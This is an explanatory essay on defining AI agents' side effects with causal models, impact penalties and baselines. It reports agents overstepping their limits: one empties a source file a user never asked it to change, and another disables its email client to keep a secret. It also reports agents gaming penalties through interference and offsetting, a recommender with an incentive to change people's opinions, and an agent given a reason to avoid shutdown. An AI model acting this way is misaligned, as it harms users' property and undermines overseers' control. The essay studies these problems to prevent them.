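# Can Sparse Causal Interventions Define an Agent's Side Effects Without Human Values?

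## Causal models, agents and the question

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings but that its task does not require. An agent here is any system that acts towards a goal, such as a robot or a language model with access to a computer. The usual example of a side effect involves a robot that has to cross a room and breaks a vase by driving into it on the straight path. The robot still reaches the far side, so it has completed its task. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, used this example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP to explain that the breakage is a side effect because the robot could have gone around the vase.

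*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early version of the example, in which a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water. The setting is reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) and a program learns whatever behaviour scores highest. A reward that mentions only the box gives the vase a weight of zero, so the robot learns to take the straight path if it scores even slightly higher than the detour. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would have to anticipate each of these and add a separate penalty for it.

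Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, connect this difficulty to the frame problem, the puzzle of how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Moving a box does not repaint the ceiling or stop the clock, and a list of such non-effects would be endless, as would a list of everything a robot must leave alone. In practice designers patch the reward each time they see bad behaviour, which is slow and does not prevent effects that nobody foresaw. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) adds that side effects can arise even when the objective matches what the user wants, because the agent's model of the world leaves things out.

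Software agents have the same problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without appending the same material twice. The agent meets the second condition by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. On 150 coding tasks of this kind, recent agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. The 37% doesn't show how often agents avoid harm in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which an earlier agent had already done the harm. Every task needed its own test, because which change counts as harmful depends on the task.

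One option is to list what the agent may do and treat everything else as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, counting any change the user did not authorise as collateral damage. Eleven language models caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, the share of successful runs with collateral damage falls to 4.1%.

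The subtraction works because an office program allows only a small set of operations on named objects, such as replying to a message or cancelling a meeting. A room has no such inventory, so a complete list of permitted changes for crossing one would have to include even the tracks in the carpet and the charge drained from the battery. The inventory can fail in software too, because an agent may do something that few people writing rules for a mail assistant would think to forbid. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and wide control over their own machines for two weeks. One agent was under pressure to keep something confidential and had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its email client altogether.

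*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, therefore calls for "a general heuristic against causing side effects". Such a heuristic needs a definition of what it means for an agent to change something, and a way to identify the separate things it could change. Causal models might provide both.

### A lamp and its switch

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with a rule that produces each of them. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write it as

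$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i), \quad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Here $\mathbf{PA}_i$ stands for the parents of $X_i$, the variables that directly cause it, and $U_i$ is noise, which covers everything the model leaves unexplained. The noise terms are independent of one another. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment, so the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a graph, in which no chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

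Take a switch and a lamp. Let $S$ be 1 when the switch is up and 0 when it is down, and let $L$ be 1 when the lamp is lit. Then

$$S := U_S, \qquad L := S \times U_L.$$

Suppose $U_S$ equals 1 with probability 0.3, so the switch is up 30% of the time, and $U_L$ equals 1 with probability 0.9, because the bulb has a loose contact. The lamp's mechanism is the rule that produces its state from the switch. This mechanism can also be written as the conditional distribution $P(L \mid S)$, in which the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the switch is up and never if it is down.

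An intervention is a change from outside the model to one or more of its mechanisms. A hard intervention replaces a rule with a constant. Taping the switch in the up position sets $S := 1$, and the lamp then lights with probability 0.9, by the same mechanism as before. Removing the bulb sets $L := 0$, so the switch no longer influences the lamp. A soft intervention alters a rule without fixing the variable's value. Fitting a worse bulb, which lights only half the time the switch is up, changes $P(L \mid S)$, but the lamp still depends on the switch. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, consider soft interventions more realistic, citing genetics, where techniques such as RNA interference are usually soft. They add that real changes of circumstance may alter several mechanisms at once.

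An intervention does not have to be intentional. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (2020) gives the example of a broom that slides down a wall and hits a light switch, turning on the light. The broom has intervened on the switch, just as a person would have by flipping it.

Interventions also show the direction of causation. A long record of switch positions and lamp states is equally consistent with the model above and with one in which the lamp moves the switch. Taking out the bulb rules out the second model, because the switch stays where it was.

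The model implies a way of splitting up the joint distribution, the table of probabilities for every combination of values. Schölkopf and colleagues call it the causal factorisation:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = P(X_1 \mid \mathbf{PA}_1) \times P(X_2 \mid \mathbf{PA}_2) \times \cdots \times P(X_n \mid \mathbf{PA}_n).$$

Each variable has one factor, and each factor is a mechanism. For the lamp this gives $P(S, L) = P(S)\,P(L \mid S)$, so the probability that the switch is up and the lamp is lit is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Probability theory also allows the opposite split, $P(L)\,P(S \mid L)$, which gives the same result. The difference between the two splits matters when something changes. Suppose a new tenant moves in and keeps the switch up 80% of the time.

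| Quantity | Factorisation it belongs to | Old tenant | New tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(S=1)$ | causal | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| $P(L=1 \mid S=1)$ | causal | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $P(L=1)$ | reversed | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| $P(S=1 \mid L=0)$ | reversed | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The one change in the flat affects only one factor of the causal split, but it affects both factors of the reversed split, even though nobody touched the wiring. Schölkopf and colleagues call a split like the reversed one entangled. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

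An agent can change a variable's value without changing the mechanism that sets it. A person who flips the switch changes the state of both the switch and the lamp, but intervenes only on the switch, because the lamp still follows its usual rule. Likewise, the robot's push overrides whatever was keeping the vase in place, but the vase then falls and breaks because of gravity and brittle china, which work as they always did. A count of the mechanisms an agent changed is therefore smaller than a count of everything that ended up different, and it includes the push without counting the breakage separately.

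### From pixels to variables

The discussion so far has assumed that the variables are given. A robot with a camera receives only brightness values, and no pixel is labelled "switch" or "vase". Latent variables are variables that we do not observe directly and have to infer from data. The mixing function, $x = g(z)$, turns the latent variables $z$ into the camera's observations $x$.

*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) uses a simple scene of two to four balls on a plane. The vector $z$ contains each ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates, so four to eight numbers describe the scene completely. The function $g$ is a graphics program that draws the balls as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The paper assumes that $g$ never draws the same image from two different arrangements, because otherwise no method could tell from the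 image where the balls were.

Causal representation learning tries to do the reverse, recovering from observations such as pixels both the latent variables and the causal relations among them. For the balls, that means training an encoder, a function $f$ that takes the image and returns the coordinates. The balls in this scene do not act on one another, so there are no causal relations to find. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) includes a scene with causal relations, in which a robot arm can press buttons on several lights. A light is more likely to be on if something presses its button or if other lights wired to it are on. After the model was trained on images, changing only its learned variable for the arm moved only the arm in the reconstructed images. When the researchers treated the same change as an intervention and computed its effects, lights could also come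 on.

The choice between pixels and variables matters a great deal when measuring what an agent has done. Switching on a lamp in a dark room changes almost every pixel in a camera's view, while a hairline crack in a vase changes a handful. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and makes a cube fall, which is a small change in the causal variables but affects pixels across much of the image. Amodei and colleagues had earlier considered penalising an agent by the distance between the state it leaves behind and some reference state, but warned that the result could depend heavily on how the state is described. For example, a spinning fan can be described as either a constant feature of the room or a continual series of changes.

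Infinitely many sets of latent variables can account for the same images, so images alone cannot identify the right set. Actions can provide the extra information that learning methods need. Ahuja and colleagues observe that someone who lifts a coffee cup moves the cup but not the other objects on the desk. Their method trains an encoder on pairs of images from before and after such an action, adjusting it until its outputs agree with guesses about how far the latent variables moved. It compares only the moments just before and just after the action. If an agent pushes a ball to the edge of a table and the ball drops in a later frame, the comparison includes the push but not the drop, just as it would separate the robot's push from the broken vase.

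### The question

In that method, the small number of variables an action touches helps identify those variables. Once the variables are learned, one could also use them to describe what the action did. If real actions change few mechanisms, and a machine can learn those mechanisms, can a side effect be defined as a change that the task did not need?

The idea looks promising in the room with the vase. A robot that takes the detour intervenes only on its own position, while one that takes the straight path also intervenes on the vase's position. The detour shows that the robot can cross the room without moving the vase, so the push is the excess intervention. The definition does not need to mention vases, and the same comparison would pick out a socket or a source file if the learned model had a variable for it. Because the comparison would not depend on whether anyone cares about the object,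 the definition would be value-free, meaning that neither its formula nor the choices required to apply it would need human judgement of what matters.

The proposal combines research on side effects with research on causal representation learning. The side-effects research supplies the examples and the idea of an unnecessary change, which it develops mostly by comparing states or the options that remain open to an agent. The causal research supplies the mechanisms and the conditions under which a machine can find them, but it uses sparse change only as an aid to learning, not as a guide to how an agent ought to behave. No published work appears to propose the combination as a definition of side effects, so the version examined here is assembled from parts of both. However, Krakovna told AXRP that a measure of impact that is both independent of human values and useful is probably impossible.

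## What counts as a side effect, and what would make the definition value-free

People use "side effect" to mean at least four things: any change an agent causes, a change it did not aim at, a change its goal did not require, or a harmful change. If a robot breaks a vase while crossing a room, the broken vase is a side effect in all four senses, so we can't use this example to tell which sense a definition captures. In other cases, a change fits some of the senses but not others. The senses also differ in how much they depend on what people value.

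### Any effect and harmful effects

The broadest option is to count every effect. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, imagines that the average surface temperature of Venus rises by one degree while an AI works on a cure for cancer. People who only want to avoid bad side effects would happily accept the warming in exchange for the cure, but people who want to keep the AI's total influence small should be alarmed, because only an immensely powerful system could warm something so distant and massive. Counting all effects can therefore be a way to measure an AI's power.

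Defining side effects as every change an agent causes is far too broad. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the case of a butterfly whose wingbeat alters all the weather on Earth a year later. A robot crossing a room also stirs the air whichever path it takes, so every path would have side effects.

Harm is much narrower, and every formal definition of it depends on what is good for somebody. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures the harm of an action as the utility a user loses compared with what they would have received under a default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) starts from a structural causal model and adds a function that scores each outcome between 0 and 1, along with a default level of utility. Other definitions are based on whether the decision caused a harm, rather than whether the person would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from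 Behaviour* (2025) gives one such definition, which also includes a utility and a baseline decision. A value-free definition of side effects therefore cannot be a definition of harm.

### Unintended and unnecessary effects

On AXRP, Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the broken eggs are not a side effect.

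"Unnecessary" is less clear than it looks. In the 2018 paper the robot has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and the vase stands on the shortest path. Taken literally, this objective does require breaking the vase, since any detour takes longer. The paper gets round this by giving the agent a total reward of

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the new state of the world departs from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot would save by hitting the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette. Someone still has to decide how much delay a vase is worth. Alex Turner, who developed a penalty of this kind, objected that talk of necessary effects pushes much of the difficulty into the word "necessary",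 because an agent can always try to push a reward a little higher.

Medicine has used the term for much longer without settling on a definition. Due (2023), in *What are Side Effects?*, reviews several definitions in use and finds counterexamples. Two American health agencies, the FDA and the CDC, equate side effects with adverse reactions, but side effects can be welcome. A man who takes finasteride for an enlarged prostate, for example, may be pleased that his hair grows thicker. The World Health Organization's definition covers unintended effects that occur at a normal dose and stem from a drug's pharmacological properties. That excludes the effects of accidental overdoses and those found in a drug's first human trials, where researchers look for side effects before anyone knows what a normal dose is. Some researchers count all the unintended effects of a therapy. If someone takes an aspirin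 for a headache, feels better, goes out and is hit by a car, this definition makes the accident a side effect of aspirin, which few people would accept.

Due proposes two conditions for a side effect. The effect must be unintended, meaning that causing it was not one of the reasons for taking the drug. It must also come from the drug's causal capacities, which are the things the drug does reliably as circumstances vary. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, thin the blood and cause rashes, but not to cause traffic accidents.

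Due supports the second condition with the philosopher James Woodward's view that a cause is something we could manipulate to change its effect. Due points out that once we fix whether the patient goes out, taking the aspirin makes no further difference to the accident. But the same argument would exclude bruising, a standard side effect, since aspirin makes no further difference to bruising once we fix how well the patient's blood clots. Due's appeal to reliability is more convincing, because aspirin thins the blood of most people who take it, whereas its link to the accident depends on the patient's plans, the street and the driver. Due adds that side effects arise when an intervention is not "surgical", Woodward's term for one that changes only the variables along the intended causal path. This is close to the idea of an excess change.

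An effect can meet Due's definition of a side effect but not Krakovna's, or the reverse. Due borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman the example of a jogger whose shoes wear down. The jogger doesn't run in order to wear down the shoes, but running reliably does so. The wear is therefore a side effect if we extend Due's conditions beyond medicine. It isn't one by Krakovna's definition, because nobody can jog in shoes without wearing them down. If a robot deliberately pushes a vase aside to shorten its trip, moving the vase is a side effect by Krakovna's definition, because the robot could have gone around it, but not by Due's, because moving it was part of the plan.

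| Case | Unintended | Unnecessary for the goal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot clips a vase and breaks it | yes | yes | yes |
| A jogger wears down a pair of shoes | yes | no | slightly |
| A cook breaks eggs for an omelette | no | no | no |
| A robot pushes a vase aside to shorten its trip | no | yes | no |
| A patient relieved of a headache goes out and is hit by a car | yes | yes | yes |

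Due's second condition removes only the car accident from the unintended effects in the table.

"Unintended" and "unnecessary" both refer to a goal, so an observer who knows the goal can apply them without judging what is good for anyone. Which effects count as side effects then depends on the goal. Thinner blood is a side effect for someone who takes aspirin for a headache and the intended effect for someone who takes it to prevent clots. If a patient and a doctor want different things from the same pill, they disagree about which of its effects is the side effect.

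An AI agent's goal could mean either the objective it pursues or what its designer intended. Defining side effects relative to the agent's objective requires no further human judgement. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) instead say that side effects occur when behaviour diverges from the designer's intent because of something the designer did not anticipate. To apply that definition, someone has to work out what the designer would have wanted in situations the designer never considered, which brings human values back in.

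### Influence that serves the goal

It is awkward to speak of a program's reasons for acting, but a causal model can do some of the same work. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses structural causal models in which one variable, $D$, is the agent's decision and another, $U$, is its utility, the score it tries to maximise. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $W$ if, under every optimal policy,

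$$\mathbb{E}[U_{W_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D].$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before it decides, and $W_d$ is the value $W$ would have taken under some other decision $d$. The left-hand side is the expected score if $W$ took that other value while the agent kept its actual decision. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on $W$ affects its score. Carey proves this can happen only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $W$ to the utility.

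Suppose a robot bumps a vase out of place on its way to a goal. If we hold the vase in place in the model, the robot arrives just as early, so moving the vase didn't improve its score. If a crate blocks the only doorway and we hold the crate in place, the robot never arrives, so moving the crate helped it reach the goal.

Carey also defines an impact incentive, which covers influence whether or not it serves the goal. An agent has an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy moves $W$ more than a set distance from its value under a baseline policy. The decision must affect both $W$ and the utility, but $W$ need not affect the utility. Influence that meets this condition but is not instrumental is a mere side effect.

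Carey's main example is a system that chooses which posts to show people and scores points for clicks. Changing people's opinions can bring more clicks, so the system has an incentive to change them. A designer could remove this incentive by scoring the system on the clicks people would have made if their opinions had stayed the same, but the posts may still change opinions as a side effect. If the designer instead penalises changes in opinion, the system has a reason to control people's opinions, because keeping them near the baseline improves its score.

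The distinction also depends on what we take the agent to be. In Q-learning, a standard training method, a program learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. If we treat the whole program as an agent pursuing reward, its influence on the next state of the world serves its goal, because that state affects the reward. If we treat the agent as only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, the same influence is a side effect, because the estimate depends only on the present state and the action. Carey notes that the physical reality is the same under both descriptions. Someone therefore has to choose the agent's boundary, though that choice may not require a view about what matters.

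Krakovna's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what the agent could have left unchanged, not on which effects contributed to the agent's success. Applying it requires something to compare the agent's behaviour with.

### The choice of baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. The 2018 paper tests this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a particular square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Nobody has eaten the sushi at the start, so a penalty for departing from the starting state can give the agent a reason to push the dish off the belt before the person gets it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) object in *SafeLife 1.0* that a starting-state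 baseline counts all natural change as a side effect.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes a problem when the belt instead carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

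The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In the 2018 experiments, this baseline led to neither interference nor offsetting, and Krakovna concluded at the time that it was the best of the three.

These tests are small, and their results depend on their layout. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version of the vase test, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward, until a change to the layout made this impossible. In the sushi test, a simple penalty for being unable to return to the starting state causes no interference, but only because the agent can never return to that state. The tests show that a baseline can create a bad incentive, but they are little help in estimating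 how often it would in a real room.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues turned against the stepwise baseline because of a case involving a door. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. Simulating the future reveals the danger when the agent opens the door, but the agent receives the penalty at that moment, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. In the inaction baseline the door stays shut and the vase stays whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

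| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi away | leaves the vase safe | closes the door |
| Inaction from the start | leaves the sushi | puts the vase back | closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi | leaves the vase safe | leaves the door open |

As the table shows, each baseline encourages the wrong behaviour in one case. The 2020 paper recommends inaction from the start as the baseline. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that the task reward could prevent offsetting by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to do this might also lead the agent to ignore the side effects of the finished state. They add that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid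 being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to separate good offsetting from bad. The agent should not undo effects downstream of the completed task, such as a rescued vase staying intact, but may undo things it did along the way, such as opening a door. This works for the vase and the door, but Filan and Krakovna discussed harder cases. People want an agent to clean up the pollution from a new nuclear power plant, but not to offset the longer lives that result from a cure for cancer. Both effects lie downstream of the completed task, so the graph alone is not enough to distinguish them. Krakovna thought such cases might require information about human preferences.

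Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and point out that doing nothing is not safe for an agent driving on a motorway. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that with a stepwise baseline, such an agent might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat the baseline only as a description of what happens by default. Bad things may happen in it, but they do not count as the agent's side effects because the agent does not cause them.

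This disagreement matters a great deal for a value-free definition, because choosing a safe baseline requires someone to judge which outcomes are acceptable. Using a default requires no such judgement, as long as it is clear what the default is. It is clear in a small simulated world where the agent has an action that does nothing, but for a car already in motion, "nothing" could mean an idle computer, a parked car or a human driver. The 2020 paper leaves the choice of baseline policy to future work.

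### Three demands on a value-free definition

A definition of side effects may need to keep human values out of its formula, keep them out of the choices needed to apply it, and still give useful verdicts. It can meet one of these demands and fail another. In the office-software benchmark *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a program detects unauthorised changes without relying on a person's or language model's judgement, and it records breaches of permission, not harm. The formula is value-free, but people had to decide what the user had authorised for each kind of task, such as whether permission to move a meeting includes permission to notify the guests. *Task Success Is Not Enough* presents its boundary as a default that others can inspect, not as the universally correct one, and also reports results under more permissive rules.

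A causal definition would need several inputs: the agent's goal, a baseline, a set of variables and a limit on how much extra time or effort the agent should spend to avoid a change. Values could enter through any of them. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure should describe the world as coarsely as possible while still capturing the differences that people care about. It would leave out the positions of air molecules but might include the colour of a vase. Choosing the variables this way would put human values into the definition, even if the formula did not refer to them explicitly.

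A definition could meet both of these demands and still be useless. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Anyone can measure mass, whatever they value, but the AI may then choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Making the penalty stricter doesn't help, because at some point the plant stops running. On AXRP, Krakovna mentioned a similar example from Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool.

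Two of Turner's sixteen requirements for an impact measure bear on these demands. The measure should be value-agnostic, so that an agent could apply it without complicated information about human goals. Turner reasoned that the measure is a safeguard in case the agent learns the wrong values, and a safeguard built on learned values would fail in that same case. The measure should also be representation-agnostic, giving roughly the same score to the same actions however we describe the world. A count of changed objects would fail this requirement, since a chair can be counted as one object or as a seat, a back and four legs. If a measure met this requirement, the choice of variables could not introduce anyone's values.

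Turner doubted that any robust, value-agnostic method could pick out separate "effects" across different descriptions and environments. Learned causal variables would have to do this. In July 2020 Turner withdrew support for grading impact measures against this list, but a value-free definition would still have to meet the two requirements.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Krakovna credited for her own doubts, argues that an impact measure can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. Shah pointed out that people could have prized human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would have been a catastrophe. A measure with no information about human values could not distinguish that world from ours. Turner replied that people who lose to such a program can still switch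 it off, whereas a real catastrophe destroys their ability to pursue many different goals. That idea underlies measures based on lost options, such as relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that some goals, such as never causing an instance of extreme suffering, become permanently unachievable after a single failure.

A definition of side effects has to do less than the measures Shah had in mind, because it only has to label effects. It need not prevent every catastrophe by itself, and it does not stop an agent from working. But the labels are of little use if they apply to every molecule of air the agent moves, or if they miss most of the effects people would want to know about.

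A causal definition should therefore pass three tests:

- **The formula** contains no measure of utility and no list of protected objects.
- **The inputs** come from the agent's task or from data, so that two people with very different values would fill them in the same way. Equally accurate descriptions of the same room also lead to the same verdict.
- **The verdicts** are right in the plain cases. The broken vase is a side effect of crossing the room, the broken eggs are not a side effect of making an omelette, and the agent is not responsible for sushi that somebody else was going to eat anyway.

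## The assumption that interventions change few mechanisms

Counting the mechanisms an agent changes can distinguish a careful robot from a careless one only if ordinary actions leave most mechanisms alone. If every way of crossing a room altered every mechanism in it, a detour around a vase and a straight path through it would get the same count. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which builds on an older idea about how mechanisms relate to one another, implies that such cases are unusual.

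### Independent mechanisms

The older idea is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the process that generates a system's variables as a set of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". This means that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about another.

Their example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Let $A$ be a station's altitude and $T$ its average annual temperature. Altitude affects temperature, so the causal factorisation is $P(A)\,P(T \mid A)$. The two countries have stations at different heights, so $P(A)$ differs between them. But air cools with height in much the same way in both countries, so $P(T \mid A)$ should be nearly the same. In the reversed factorisation, $P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$, both factors differ between the countries.

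Both parts of the principle hold here. Moving half the Austrian stations uphill would not change how cold it is at 2,000 metres, and a full list of the stations' altitudes would not help anyone work out how fast air cools with height.

The principle applies to mechanisms, so variables can still be dependent. Altitude and temperature, for example, are strongly correlated even though the mechanisms behind them are independent. Schölkopf and colleagues make "no information" precise by writing each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo et al., 2024) uses a statistical version, in which each mechanism has its own random parameter and the parameters are independent. Learning how high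 a country's stations are would then leave our estimate of the cooling rate unchanged.

### From independence to sparsity

The hypothesis is cautiously worded. In 2021 Schölkopf and colleagues wrote that "small distribution changes tend to manifest themselves" sparsely or locally among the causal factors, and that they "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously". The word "small" excludes large changes such as an earthquake, while "tend" and "usually" allow exceptions among small changes too. Even if the hypothesis is true, a particular action could therefore change many mechanisms or all of them.

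"Not all" is also much weaker than "few". Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, turn the hypothesis into a formal assumption:

$$0 < |\mathcal{I}^e| < d.$$

Here $d$ is the number of mechanisms, and $\mathcal{I}^e$ is the set of mechanisms that changed in environment $e$. An environment is a setting that supplies data, such as a country or a period. In a model with 100 mechanisms, this condition would hold even if 99 of them changed. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, that each mechanism differs between two environments with a probability below one half. That still allows almost 50 of the 100 mechanisms to change on average.

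Schölkopf and colleagues present the hypothesis as a consequence of independent mechanisms, but independence alone doesn't imply it. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each mechanism changes, and each coin comes up "change" nine times in ten. The principle would hold, because no change would force or reveal any other, yet most mechanisms would change. Independence only prevents one change from causing others. To expect few changes, we also need a reason to think that each mechanism seldom changes.

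Early versions of the idea were about what stays fixed under an intervention rather than how much changes. The economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation in a model leaves the others intact. Herbert Simon proposed the invariance criterion, by which the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues call Simon's criterion an intellectual ancestor of their hypothesis.

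Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to expect few changes in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. They wrote that agents generally find it difficult to influence many causal variables at a time. They called this "a property of the world" and used it to learn causal direction from how quickly a model adapts to a change. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) explains that an action happens at a particular place and time, so it can directly affect only a few high-level variables, and everything else that changes is a consequence. The paper also notes that people can often explain a change in a single sentence.

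The argument from place and time is plausible for a robot arm if the variables are coarse enough to ignore the many air molecules that even a small movement pushes. It is less convincing for a software agent, which can send one command to a thousand machines. The argument from language is weaker, because speakers leave out whatever they think doesn't matter. "Someone locked the door" is a short explanation partly because nobody cares about the fingerprints on the handle. If the sparsity comes from what people choose to mention, it already contains a human judgement of what matters.

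### Four kinds of sparsity

Researchers use the word "sparse" for at least four claims:

- The causal graph has few arrows.
- Few mechanisms differ between two environments.
- An action directly moves few latent variables.
- An action affects few variables in the end.

Sparse shifts, in which few mechanisms change, are easy to confuse with sparse graphs, which have few arrows, because the terms are similar. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses "sparse mechanism constraints" for the requirement that each learned factor depend on few parents or auxiliary variables, which limits arrows rather than shifts. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* describes sparse change as "different but related to" a sparse graph. Sparse shifts can occur even in a graph that is not sparse at all, and Perry and colleagues illustrate them with one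 that has an arrow between every pair of variables.

None of the other claims implies that few variables are affected in the end, which is what matters most for a measure of side effects. A counterexample is a row of 100 dominoes in which each domino has a variable for whether it has fallen, and each variable after the first depends only on the one before it. The graph has 99 arrows out of a possible 4,950. A person who pushes the first domino changes one mechanism and directly affects one variable, but all 100 dominoes fall.

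| Case | Arrows | Mechanisms changed | Variables moved directly | Variables affected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the first of 100 dominoes | 99 of 4,950 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Pushing the last of 100 dominoes | 99 of 4,950 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving the last of 100 variables when each depends on all the earlier ones | 4,950 of 4,950 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitting a worse bulb while the switch is down | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

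What matters is where in the graph the agent acts. If $I$ is the set of variables whose mechanisms it changes, then

$$\text{affected variables} \subseteq I \cup \text{descendants}(I),$$

where the descendants are all the variables that a chain of arrows leads to from $I$. The first domino has 99 descendants and the last has none. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) makes use of this spread, searching for the mechanisms whose replacement would best explain how a whole system moved from one state to another.

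Ahuja and colleagues explicitly set downstream effects aside by comparing only the moments just before and just after an action. An appendix to their paper describes what happens later. Suppose an action shifts the latent variable $Z_k$ by an amount $\delta$. At that moment the latent state is

$$(z_1, \dots, z_k + \delta, \dots, z_d),$$

which differs from the earlier state in one place. The variables that $Z_k$ directly causes change next, then the variables those cause, until the change has reached every descendant of $Z_k$. Work on causal interventions, they note, usually compares the state before the action with the state long afterwards.

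The early comparison is enough for learning the variables, but the choice of comparison can determine the result when measuring side effects. For example, pushing the first domino counts as one change in the early comparison and a hundred in the late one.

Small changes can also add up. Perry and colleagues point out that even if any two environments differ in only a few mechanisms, a large collection of environments may differ in all of them. Similarly, an agent that changes one mechanism an hour could change every mechanism in a house within a week, even though each hour's change would look sparse on its own.

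### The world or the description

Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of influencing many variables a property of the world, but they expect sparse changes only if the model represents its knowledge in "an appropriately modularized way". This condition matters because the same change can be sparse in one representation and not in another. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, a person turns their head to the side, which shifts the horizontal coordinate of every object in the room if coordinates are measured from the eye. If they are measured from a corner of the room, the objects stay where they are and only the direction of the head changes.

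*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) goes further and builds sparsity into the definition of causation. It starts with a set of elementary actions, the simplest things anyone can do to a system, and defines the causal structure so that each action changes only one mechanism.

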